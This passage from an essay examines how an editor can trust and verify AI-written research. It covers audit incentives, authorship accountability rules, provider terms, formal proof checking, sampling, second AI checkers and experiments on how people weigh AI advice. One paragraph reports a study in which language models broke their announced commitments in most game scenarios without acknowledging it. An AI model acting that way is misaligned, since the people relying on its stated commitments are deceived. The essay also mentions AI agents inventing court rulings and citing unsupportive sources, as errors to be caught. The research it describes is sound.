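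Game theorists have a simple condition for when this motive is strong enough. Suppose good work earns the colleague *v* in each period, and cheating once would gain him an extra *g* but end the relationship. His discount factor, *δ*, is what a benefit in the next period is worth to him as a share of the same benefit now. It covers both his impatience and the chance that the relationship will end for some other reason. The future work that he would lose by cheating is worth *δv* + *δ*²*v* + … to him now, or *δv*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty pays when this is at least *g*, which means

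*δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *v*)

If *v* is 10 and *g* is 50, the discount factor must be at least 0.83. At 0.9, the future of the relationship is worth 90 to him, so he should stay honest. At 0.8 it is worth only 40, and he gains more by cheating. Even a perfectly patient colleague would need to expect, after each memo, at least an 83 per cent chance of writing another. The condition fails for someone writing a last memo before retirement, unless he has something else to lose, such as his reputation with other editors.

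It also assumes that cheating is always discovered. If it is discovered only with probability *q*, the threshold rises to *g*/(*g* + *qv*). Suppose he invents one of the forty claims, and the editor checks five at random with a detection rate of 80 per cent. Then *q* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.98. If he invents ten claims for the same gain, she has about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the threshold falls to 0.88. A few random checks are therefore much better at deterring him from inventing many claims than from inventing one.

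Random checks of this kind are audits, and they can be worth making even if they never find an error. A colleague who knows that the editor may check any of his forty claims has a reason to get them all right. She overlooked this benefit when she worked out whether a check was worth making, because she counted only the errors it would catch. The benefit depends on the colleague being unable to predict which claims she will check. If she always checked the first five, he could make up the others without being caught.

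The penalty also has to be large enough. With a one in ten chance of discovery, a gain of 50 requires a penalty of at least 500, far more than the relationship's value of 90 at a discount factor of 0.9. Professional disgrace can make up the difference where institutions detect and punish misconduct, though Frost-Arnold showed that they do so inconsistently.

### What an agent has to lose

Critics object that Hardin describes only reliability, not trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well to keep them around as objects of his sexual daydreams. He counts as trustworthy on Hardin's account because he values the relationship. The objection seems right about trustworthiness. It matters less to an editor who wants accurate quotations by tonight, although a colleague who is careful only because he values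 her business may stop being careful when he no longer needs it.

It is hard to see how even this limited motive would work for an AI agent. If the editor catches it inventing a court ruling and stops using it, the company loses a customer, but the agent has no income or career to lose. Without stored memory, it also will not remember the incident in its next conversation.

A model might still act as if future dealings mattered, because it learned from text by people for whom they do. The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models played a game in which they could give up some of their own payoff to help one another. Most of them, especially the reasoning models, cooperated more when the discount factor was higher, meaning that future rounds counted for more. *CoopEval* (2026) found that showing models how others had behaved in the past helped cooperation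 more when further rounds were less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models also cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the last round than with players who had no history.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games with no later rounds. In one, each player announces how many fish it will take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many, and then chooses in private. Across the six games, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and their reasoning usually contained no acknowledgement that they were breaking a promise. However, Shi and colleagues had assigned the announcements, and a person might not feel bound by a promise they hadn't made themselves either.

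Training is perhaps the closest thing to a penalty. If developers find that a model invents rulings, they can train the next version to do so less often. But this is more like changing a colleague's character than fining him, and it affects only the kinds of error developers discover.

The editor therefore can't expect her checks to deter the agent from careless work as they might deter her colleague. Telling the agent that she will check five claims may improve its work, because instructions affect what models produce. But if the agent has no stored memory, telling it this will work equally well whether or not she ever checks. Checking its memo helps her only by finding errors and adding to its track record. This partly offsets the advantage the agent seemed to have earlier, which was that checking its work used up no goodwill.

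### Names on the paper

Academic publishers have responded to this gap by requiring a person to answer for the work. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, recommends four conditions for authorship: contributing substantially to the research, helping to write or critically review the paper, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for all of it. Accountability means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity. An author should also know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. Under such a rule, one of Hardwig's 99 physicists would have to know whom to ask about a colleague's measurements, but wouldn't have to be able to repeat them.

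An AI agent might meet the first condition by analysing the data, but it is hard to see how it could meet the last. The ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list AI as an author and makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with it. The publisher Longwoods explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology* that AI tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

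This rule has remained in place even where others have loosened. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned text generated by language models from its 2026 papers. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it, but that humans remain fully responsible and AI systems still can't be authors.

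Some institutions also penalize unchecked work. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI-generated material. Maruccia (2026) reports that banned authors must then publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return. That is a heavy penalty for a researcher, but how likely an author is to incur it depends on the kind of error. One of the signs is a leftover chatbot remark such as "here is a summary", which exposes an author who never read the paper. An author who read it carefully but accepted a wrong figure is much less likely to be banned.

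The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying more demanding submission rules for 2027. Submissions are public and name their authors, and nobody may be an author on more than five. All authors must be human and are fully responsible for the contents. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

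STOC's organisers argue in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They want authors who are willing to stand behind their work and can answer basic questions about it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and give the talk. AI may help prepare the talk but not deliver it. The organisers will withdraw a paper if its video doesn't arrive, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor.

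A name on a paper identifies someone to blame, and the video tests whether that person can explain the work. The test is limited because reviewers don't have to watch the video, and an author may understand the main idea of a proof without having checked every step. The organisers describe all these rules as experiments. The editor could do something similar with little effort by asking whoever hands her an AI-written memo to talk her through two or three of its claims. If he can't say where a figure came from, she has little reason to trust it just because his name is on the memo.

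### What the provider undertakes

The company behind the agent could also answer for its errors, since the company outlasts any one conversation or model version. In practice, providers promise much less than a colleague does. In its December 2024 terms of use for users outside Europe, OpenAI told people to evaluate output for accuracy and capped its own liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was more. An editor who lost a libel case over a conviction the agent had invented could hardly recover her losses under such terms.

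In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November of that year it also committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all such models for at least as long as the company exists. The notice gives the editor time to test a replacement on her own kind of work, and the preserved weights mean that somebody could in principle run the old model again to investigate an error. But neither commitment entitles her to keep using the old model or guarantees that the new one will check quotations as well.

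Where contracts promise little, a company may still do good work to protect its reputation. Hardin's argument fits companies quite well, because they expect to be in business for years and want their customers to stay. But a company's decisions depend on how many customers leave. Suppose a provider earns a profit of 10 a month from each of 100,000 customers, has a monthly discount factor of 0.98, and could save a million by skipping a round of accuracy tests. Each customer who leaves costs it 490 in future profit, so skipping the tests pays unless about 2,040 customers, or 2 per cent, leave because of it. The editor's departure makes almost no difference to the provider, whereas her colleague might lose a large part of his income if she stopped giving him work.

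Customers also have to notice errors before they can leave over them. They can tell at once whether an agent is slow or unpleasant to use, but they may never learn that it got a date wrong. A company concerned about its reputation therefore has more reason to improve what customers can see than what they can't. Public tests can narrow this gap by revealing hidden errors to many customers at once, if the tests cover the kind of work those customers do.

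Even a well-earned reputation applies to the company's products in general. The colleague puts his name to claim seventeen, and if it is wrong, the editor can ask him what he looked at and whether he made the same mistake elsewhere in the memo. Nobody at the company has seen the claim. Unlike him, its engineers may be able to fix a whole class of errors for thousands of users, but that won't help the editor work out which of tonight's other claims are affected.

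A provider could come closer to taking the colleague's place by making promises about particular work, such as promising compensation whenever its agent cites a court case that doesn't exist. That would give the company a direct interest in each citation. Without such a promise, the editor is better off if a colleague runs the agent and signs the memo, because he wants to protect his reputation with her and her random checks give him a reason to read the memo before passing it on. If she runs the agent herself, she is the one the newspaper's lawyer will ask about claim seventeen.

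## Ways of checking research and reporting

An editor who will have to answer for a claim in an AI agent's report may decide to check it herself, and how much work that takes depends on the claim. If the agent reports that a court ruled against a company on 3 May, she can open the ruling and read the date. If it reports that no court has ever ruled against the company, she would have to search the records of every court that might have heard a case.

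A mathematical result can be much harder to find than to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about functions built from polynomials, which move points around in space. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can move every point back. Mathematicians had worked on the general version since 1939, and several published arguments for it contained subtle errors. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the language model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, the counterexample fits into a single social media post. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant to confirm that it is constant and non-zero, then confirming that two different points land in the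 same place, which means no function could move both back.

Checking is quick when the work includes something a checker can test directly, such as a formula, a recording or a page number. It can take as long as the original work when the checker has to confirm that something doesn't exist or notice something the author left out. The table lists the main checks, roughly from most to least conclusive about what they cover. Some of the less conclusive checks can catch errors that the stronger ones miss.

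| Check | What the checker needs | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms | A statement that doesn't say what its author meant |
| Rerunning an analysis | The code, the data and the same software | The code produces the reported result | Wrong methods and wrong data |
| Tracing a claim to its source | The claim and the source | The source supports the claim | Errors in the source, and facts left out |
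| Independent repetition | The question and a second researcher | The result doesn't depend on one researcher's slips | Mistakes that both researchers make |
| Sampling | A list of claims and a way to check each | Roughly how many claims are wrong | Most of the individual errors |
| Reading for plausibility | The text and a reader who knows the subject | The text fits what the reader knows | Errors that look reasonable |

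### Proofs too long to read

Lean is a programming language that can express both a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing an ideal job for an unreliable language model. If the model writes nonsense, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again.

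A proof's length is much less of an obstacle when a machine can check it. When Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, he published about 17 million lines of Lean, which no human could digest. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

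OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication the same month shows what people still have to judge. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns in the obvious way takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81. By 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. According to Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI published a proof in October that the exponent is at most 9/4, and proved in November that no method can achieve a lower one.

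The October result is that a fast enough method exists, and outside researchers soon proved it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof that constructs such a method. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual four operations) and showed that this kind of argument cannot get below 9/4. Besides confirming the result, this work added to it, which running a proof checker would not have done.

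The November result is harder to check by hand because it rules out every possible method with a lower exponent, and the 111-page manuscript depends on other new papers. But OpenAI also formalized the exponent in Lean, so a reader can find out what the machine-checked proof establishes by reading the formal statement in one short file. The formal statement describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The theorem is that the exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field.

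That differs slightly from the manuscript's main theorem, which also allows division. The difference hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can't improve it over infinite fields. The manuscript also gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size of matrix. The formal statement doesn't include this exact figure, so anyone who wants to use it has to rely on the manuscript. Readers have good reason to keep track of which parts have a formal proof, since in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts after somebody found a sign error.

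Someone reading a proof to check it can also find things they weren't looking for. To establish the lower bound, OpenAI's model used a result about how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect duplicates in a list, a problem on which researchers had made little progress since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't presented this result as a discovery in its own right, but Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the manuscript, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

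### Programs that cannot crash

Programmers can prove properties of software in the same way, but until recently this took too much work for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. But the seL4 proof shows that the code meets a detailed specification, while Claude's proofs show that certain programs don't crash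 or misuse memory.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see if any crash it. These tests can't cover every input, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. Claude turned the tests into formal statements about all inputs up to a certain size and wrote proofs of them. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. When Claude found a bug, it could fix the code and prove the fixed version safe. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it.

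EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs, which cover only 239 entry points into the libraries' code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. A program that enters a library by another route has no such guarantee. An image decoder that never crashes might still produce the wrong picture.

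Somebody therefore has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people want the program to do. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of names and writes a statement requiring only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that this is harder for software than for mathematics, whose rules are well established, because designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people start using a program.

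An experiment with Claude Mythos 5 suggests that checking code works much better when the checker knows what the code should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model old versions of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. Given only the code, the model found 11 of the bugs by reviewing it and 8 by trying to write informal proofs that it was correct. When the researchers also told it the rule, it found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting proofs. Some of the bugs were public before Anthropic trained the model, so it may have remembered a few, but that can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers used the same model with and without the rule.

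Even a correct formal statement may not match the software that people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a mathematical proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a formal description in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check whether they do. A tool like this could one day assure the editor that her provider hasn't quietly replaced the model she tested, but not that the model's replies are true. At present it needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model without a proof.

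### The code runs

Most research comes with no formal statement, but much of it comes with code. A colleague who reruns the code on the same data and gets the published number knows that nobody mistyped it or made it up afterwards. But rerunning the code also repeats any mistake in it. In #fincap, for example, rerunning the AI programs that reported impossibly fast growth would presumably have produced the same figures.

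For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked researchers, nearly all at American universities, to describe one recent task in which AI had written code for them and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. They collected the accounts in the summer of 2025. Of the 506 usable accounts, 52.8 per cent mentioned running the code, 22.5 per cent looking at its output, 19.4 per cent reading the code and 7.5 per cent comparing the result with a known one. Only 2.8 per cent mentioned automated tests, 2.0 per cent asking another person and 0.4 per cent (two people) asking a second AI tool.

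Respondents were answering from memory, and some may have left out checks they took for granted. Still, about a third said they regularly use code review, and 28.7 per cent said they regularly write automated tests. Many more respondents therefore knew of stronger checks than reported using them on this occasion. One admitted that as a job became longer and more complicated, they read less of the code and just ran it to see what happened.

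Running the code is a good check if the task was to get rid of an error message. It is a much weaker check if the task was to merge two sets of medical records, because a program that drops every patient with an accent in their name may run without error. One respondent avoided this problem by first running the program on two tiny data files for which the right answer was obvious. Another tried a statistical program on a small dataset whose result was already known. Such tests add little work and can expose mistakes that a rerun would repeat.

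Respondents' confidence in judging the output was not reliably related to which checks they reported, or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. So if a colleague assures the editor that the AI system's calculation is fine, she should ask what he did to check it.

### An article with accurate quotations

Suppose a reporter writes that a housing company ignored complaints about damp in a block of flats. The article cites a court ruling and quotes three tenants, including one who says that the repair team "never came". In the recording, she says it never came on time. Anyone who compares the quotation with the recording will find the mistake. They can also read the ruling to check whether it concerned this building.

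The reporter never called the company's repairs manager, who could have explained that a contractor fixed the damp in March. The article doesn't mention her, so an editor who traces every sentence to its source won't notice the missing interview. The reporter also spoke to twelve tenants but quoted only the three who had complaints. Every quotation matches its recording now that the misquotation has been corrected, but the article still gives readers a false impression of the building.

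To find these faults, the editor needs material from outside the article. She can ask for a list of everyone the reporter called, listen to some of the unused interviews, and send the company the main accusations before printing them. If an AI agent did the research, its log may show pages that it opened and then ignored, but it won't show pages that the agent should have opened and didn't.

Williams notes that a lawyer can find a decision that an AI tool missed only by redoing the research. This is a practical problem; a New York judge has said that ignoring binding appeal court decisions is a major failing of AI-generated filings.

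In independent repetition, a second researcher redoes the work. This works best if she receives the question without the first researcher's answer. Comparing the two sets of findings can also show roughly how much both missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the first researcher finds 20 relevant facts and the second finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second has found 12 of the first's 20, or 60 per cent. If she has found 60 per cent of all relevant facts, her 15 imply a total of 25. Together the two have found 23, so about two are still missing.

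The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same facts, for instance because neither searched in Portuguese. Repetition can also produce a disagreement without resolving it. When the #fincap teams reported different trends from the same trades, the comparison showed that the answer depended on the method, but not which method was best. Because repetition can double the work, the editor would probably save it for the few accusations on which the whole article depends.

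### Five claims out of forty

Sampling is affordable but catches few individual errors. Suppose 5 of the memo's 40 claims are false and the editor checks 5 at random. The chance that the first one she picks is true is 35/40. If it is, the chance for the second is 34/39, and so on. The chance that she misses all the false claims is

35/40 × 34/39 × 33/38 × 32/37 × 31/36 ≈ 0.49

That assumes her checks are perfect. If each check finds only 80 per cent of errors, the chance that she finds nothing wrong rises to about 58 per cent. The table gives the chance of missing every false claim when the checks are perfect.

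| Claims checked | 1 of 40 false | 5 of 40 false | 10 of 40 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 49% | 22% |
| 10 | 75% | 22% | 4% |
| 20 | 50% | 2% | 0.02% |

If the editor checks five claims at random, she will find an average of 0.6 of the five false ones, so even after correcting those, she would print more than four on average. A sample is therefore more useful for judging the memo than for correcting it. She could send back the whole memo if any of the five claims she checks is false. She would then send back a memo with ten false claims 78 per cent of the time, but one with a single false claim only about 12 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of sending back a memo with five false claims, she would need to check 18 claims.

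These figures are valid only if the sample is random. If she picks the claims that are easiest to look up, she learns mostly about dates and sums, and very little about whether the agent described a long judgment fairly. She also needs a complete list of the memo's claims to sample from, and as with source tracing, that list won't include facts the memo leaves out.

### Plausible, explained and cited

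The editor reads all forty claims anyway, so looking for implausible ones takes almost no extra time. She may notice that a company founded in 1987 can't have celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2026. But if the ruling came on 5 May and the memo gives 3 May, nothing looks wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found that some scientists treated looking at a chart as enough to check it. One respondent called a chart "literally visually validated". Looking can show that the bars have the right colours, but it may not reveal that the chart was drawn from the wrong column of data.

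An explanation may make a claim more convincing without making it much more likely to be true. If the editor asks the agent why it gave 3 May, it may reply with a clear account of the hearing and the judge's reasoning. Suppose it can produce an equally convincing account for 95 per cent of its true claims and 90 per cent of its false ones. If the odds that the date was right were 9 to 1 before she asked, the account raises them only to 9.5 to 1. It is weak evidence because she would probably have heard something similar if the date had been wrong.

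O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice whether or not it was right. Fourteen of their own respondents had asked an AI tool to explain its code. Asking for an explanation can help if the person then checks it, as one scientist did by asking for each step of a derivation and verifying it.

A citation helps check a claim only if somebody reads the source. AI agents often cite real, relevant pages that don't support the claim, so a working link alone is fairly weak evidence.

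### A second AI system

Another AI system can check all forty claims while the editor checks five. But language models learn from much the same websites and books, and developers train them in similar ways, so two models may make the same mistakes. If a widely copied news story gives the wrong date for a ruling, both may have learned that date. If they search the web instead, both may find the same story.

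Suppose 4 of the 40 claims are false, and each AI checker catches 80 per cent of the errors it can recognise. If the checkers can recognise any error and their mistakes are independent, one checker leaves an average of 0.8 false claims and a second reduces this to 0.16. If two of the four false claims come from errors common to all the models, the checkers can't recognise those two, so the first checker leaves an average of 2.4 false claims and the second 2.08. More checkers of this kind cannot reduce the number below 2.

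Such overlap appears to be common. In a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company overlapped more, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Those models are old, and answering test questions is different from checking a research memo, so the rate for the editor's work could be higher or lower.

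Individual AI reviewers have become much better at finding errors. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic tested models on 21 old bugs, giving them only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Later models had an advantage because they remembered many of the bugs. On the nine that no model remembered, the three found none, one and five, so even the best missed nearly half.

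Independent proof checkers can accept the same incorrect proof. The Collatz conjecture states that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, will eventually produce 1 from any positive whole number. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that two unrelated bugs let it through. Lean's kernel skipped a check that nanoda performed, but the week-old version of nanoda used had a different bug that let the same expression through. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

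In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that outside checkers are worth the trouble. He knows of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compares using them to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. But after the Collatz incident, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that the outside checker nanoda caught every bug the system found. This shows that a separately built checker can catch errors that the main one would accept, but not that this happens often in ordinary work, since the bugs came from a deliberate search.

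Lean's developers have since made their checkers more independent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with the language. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that its checking method is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the two aren't fully independent, and a fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still make it accept a bad proof. Another checker, con-ron, therefore uses the same method in the programming language Rust, which is unlikely to have the same fault. A second check takes little time, since con-leche can check all of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

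The editor can't get that degree of independence for a memo, but she can do better than asking the same agent twice. She could ask a model from a different company for the date of the court's ruling, without telling it the first agent's answer. For quotations, she could use an ordinary program to compare the text with the source character by character. The program can't determine whether a quotation is fair, but it won't misread the words as a language model might.

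She can also measure how good the second system is by planting errors. If she adds ten false claims to an old memo she has already checked, and the system finds eight, its detection rate is probably around 80 per cent. The number of true claims it rejects shows how many false alarms to expect. The planted errors should resemble the ones her agent makes, because a system that spots absurd dates may still miss a slightly altered quotation.

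### Evidence for checking less

Lawyers have a formal reason to want such measurements. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on AI, they should check a tool's output in proportion to the task and the tool, but they can check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. But as Williams found, the rules and guidance in New York repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured, and institutions use training, checklists and policies instead. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm already had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently.

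For each legal task, Williams wants researchers to measure how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. These correspond to 1 − *p*, *L* and *d* in the editor's formula for deciding whether a check is worthwhile. He proposes public sets of test documents with reference answers, so that people can compare tools on the same work. Because public tests rarely match a particular lawyer's documents, he also proposes software that would let a court or legal aid office run the same kind of test on its own confidential files.

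Each result would state the task, the type of document, the jurisdiction and the version of the tool. Somebody would have to repeat the test when the tool or the law changed. Users would set their own limits, because an invented citation does much more harm in a court filing than in an early research memo. The hardest part may be agreeing on the reference answers, since lawyers often disagree about what makes a legal argument correct. Williams does not say who should settle these disagreements.

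A newsroom could start with a much simpler method. For each claim she checks, the editor could record its type, the agent's version, how she checked it and whether it was right. After a few hundred checks, the record might justify looking up fewer dates and more quotations. It wouldn't include facts the memos left out, so she would occasionally need someone to redo a memo's research from the beginning.

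## How people weigh human and AI advice

A log of past checks can show the editor how often her agent is right. But experiments suggest that people often fail to use such information sensibly when an agent contradicts them or when they have just caught it in a mistake.

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it forecast better than a human did, a pattern researchers now call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. These two findings, the best known on the subject, conflict less than they appear to, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's generally had not.

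Experiments of this kind usually measure weight on advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight is

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their own estimate towards the advised one, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it. If the editor guesses that 200 tenants signed a petition, her agent says 300 and she settles on 230, her weight on its advice is 0.3. People typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even where averaging the two estimates would be more accurate, according to research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

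The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the editor and her adviser are. Let *s* be the typical size of the editor's own errors and *a* the typical size of her adviser's. If the errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the weight that minimises her expected squared error is *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²). The weight is 0.5 for an equally good adviser and 0.8 for one whose errors are half the size of hers. A weight of 0.45 may therefore be too high for one adviser and too low for another. An experiment that changes only the label on the advice can show whether the label affects the weight people give it, but not which group got the weight right.

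If her errors and the adviser's tend to go in the same direction, she should defer to the better adviser even more. With a correlation of 0.5, the weight of 0.8 rises to 1, because her own guess no longer adds anything. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that seeing an AI system's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of what they already knew.

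Other experiments found no clear preference for either kind of adviser. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, which studied how people choose job candidates, reports little evidence overall that people were averse to AI advice or preferred it. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* used a loan-decision task, in which people departed further from both human and AI recommendations after a failure but said they trusted the human more. What people say about AI advice can differ from how they use it, and the difference was larger in an experiment with teachers.

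### Five out of ten

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 working teachers in Greece reviewed a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one student exercise from their own subject, with its five answers marked correct or incorrect. Some saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the recommended 5 was harsh, while the others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the recommended grade came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

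When the recommended grade was harsh, the average distance was 1.39 points if teachers thought the grade came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI system. The difference was 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. After adjusting for characteristics such as teachers' subject, age and county, Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, the figure that they and the press coverage report.

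Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected when they attributed it to a colleague. The harsh grade was three points too low, and their own grades were still off by 1.39 points on average, so they removed only a little over half of the error even with the marked answers in front of them. They did worse with lenient grades, where they were off by about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI system, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate for lenient grades is too imprecise to rule out a label effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but an analysis of both cases together found that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

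The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological literacy highly. Among older teachers, science teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology, the extra deference was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' uncertainty ranges overlap.

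On average, these teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, and they rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." This illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since anyone predicting the teachers' behaviour from a survey of their trust in AI would have been wrong.

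Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability, but teachers reported those views after choosing their grades. Teachers also rated the colleague's ability above the AI system's even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI system because it seemed more able.

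Real grading rarely comes with a list of which answers are right, and a teacher's only reward here was a €0.50 donation to charity. If the pattern extends to fact-checking, it matters most when the editor asks an AI tool to review her colleague's memo. She might strike out true claims because the tool marked them false, even though she would have argued with a colleague who marked them false.

### After the first mistake

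Each teacher saw a single grade from a source with no track record. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a software vendor's summary of two experiments published in the journal *AI and Society*, describes how people responded when a previously accurate adviser made an obvious mistake. Participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness, which has no right answer, with advice from either an AI system or a human expert. After the mistake, the adviser said nothing, apologised, or apologised and gave a reason.

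The weight participants gave to advice fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI system and 0.34 for the human expert. Their stated confidence in the advice did not show this difference. A simple apology from the AI system did not restore reliance. In the weight task, an apology that blamed an external cause, such as a lack of similar images in the data given to the system, restored more reliance than one that admitted the system's own limitations.

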